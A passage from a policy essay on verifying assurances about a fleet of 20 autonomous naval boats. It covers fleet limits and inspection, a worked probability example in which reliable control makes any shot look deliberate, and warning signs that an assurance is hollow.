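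Refusing to discuss safety would probably not stop navies that already want these boats, and it would leave their neighbours facing boats with no agreed rules. But an assurance about 20 boats should not automatically cover the next 180. The agreement could lapse if the fleet exceeds its declared size, which would give the owner a reason to stay within the limit. Inspectors would count the boats in port and look for deliveries from the shipyard.

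### When proven control makes an accident look deliberate

An owner that convincingly proves its boats are under control also loses the excuse that a shot was a mistake. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the owner orders an unlawful shot and a 1 in 100 chance that a boat fires by mistake. If a boat fires, the odds are ten to one that it was a mistake, and the rival has good reason to wait for an explanation.

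Suppose the package works and cuts the chance of a mistake to 1 in 10,000. Shots become ten times rarer, but when one does occur, the odds are now ten to one that somebody ordered it. The owner's evidence of control therefore supports the rival's case for retaliating.

This could cancel the package's whole effect on the risk of war. If the rival went to war over one apparent accident in 20 but over one apparent attack in two, the yearly risk of war would be about 1 in 1,800 both before and after the package. These numbers are invented to show the problem. Even in this example, the package would have prevented many deaths from mistaken shots.

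An owner does better to publish an expected failure rate above zero and keep the sealed records than to stay vague about how good its control is. Vagueness would preserve the excuse of a malfunction, but it would also preserve it for a government planning an attack, and the rival would know this. If the sealed records point to a fault, the rival has evidence to weigh against the ten-to-one odds. The records and the joint commission therefore become more important as the boats become more reliable, although an owner with a nearly perfect safety record may be tempted to drop them as unnecessary.

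### Signs that an assurance is hollow

The rival can learn more from how the owner behaves after it has agreed to something than from a refusal to admit inspectors. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper about AI companies, offers useful questions for judging any signal: how easily somebody could fake it, how its meaning depends on context, and how that meaning changes over time. Horowitz's suggestion at the 2021 panel was to judge how responsible an armed force is by what it actually deploys. For the 20 boats, the rival should become suspicious if:

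- the owner chooses the boats, the date and the weather for every trial;
- it moves boats from the navy to a coastguard or contractor that the pledge does not cover;
- it reports no faults at all after a year of patrols in bad weather;
- it repeatedly makes "emergency" changes to the locks just before inspections;
- its shipyards train enough crews to remove every lock in a weekend;
- as tension rises, it issues more statements about human control and lets in fewer inspectors.
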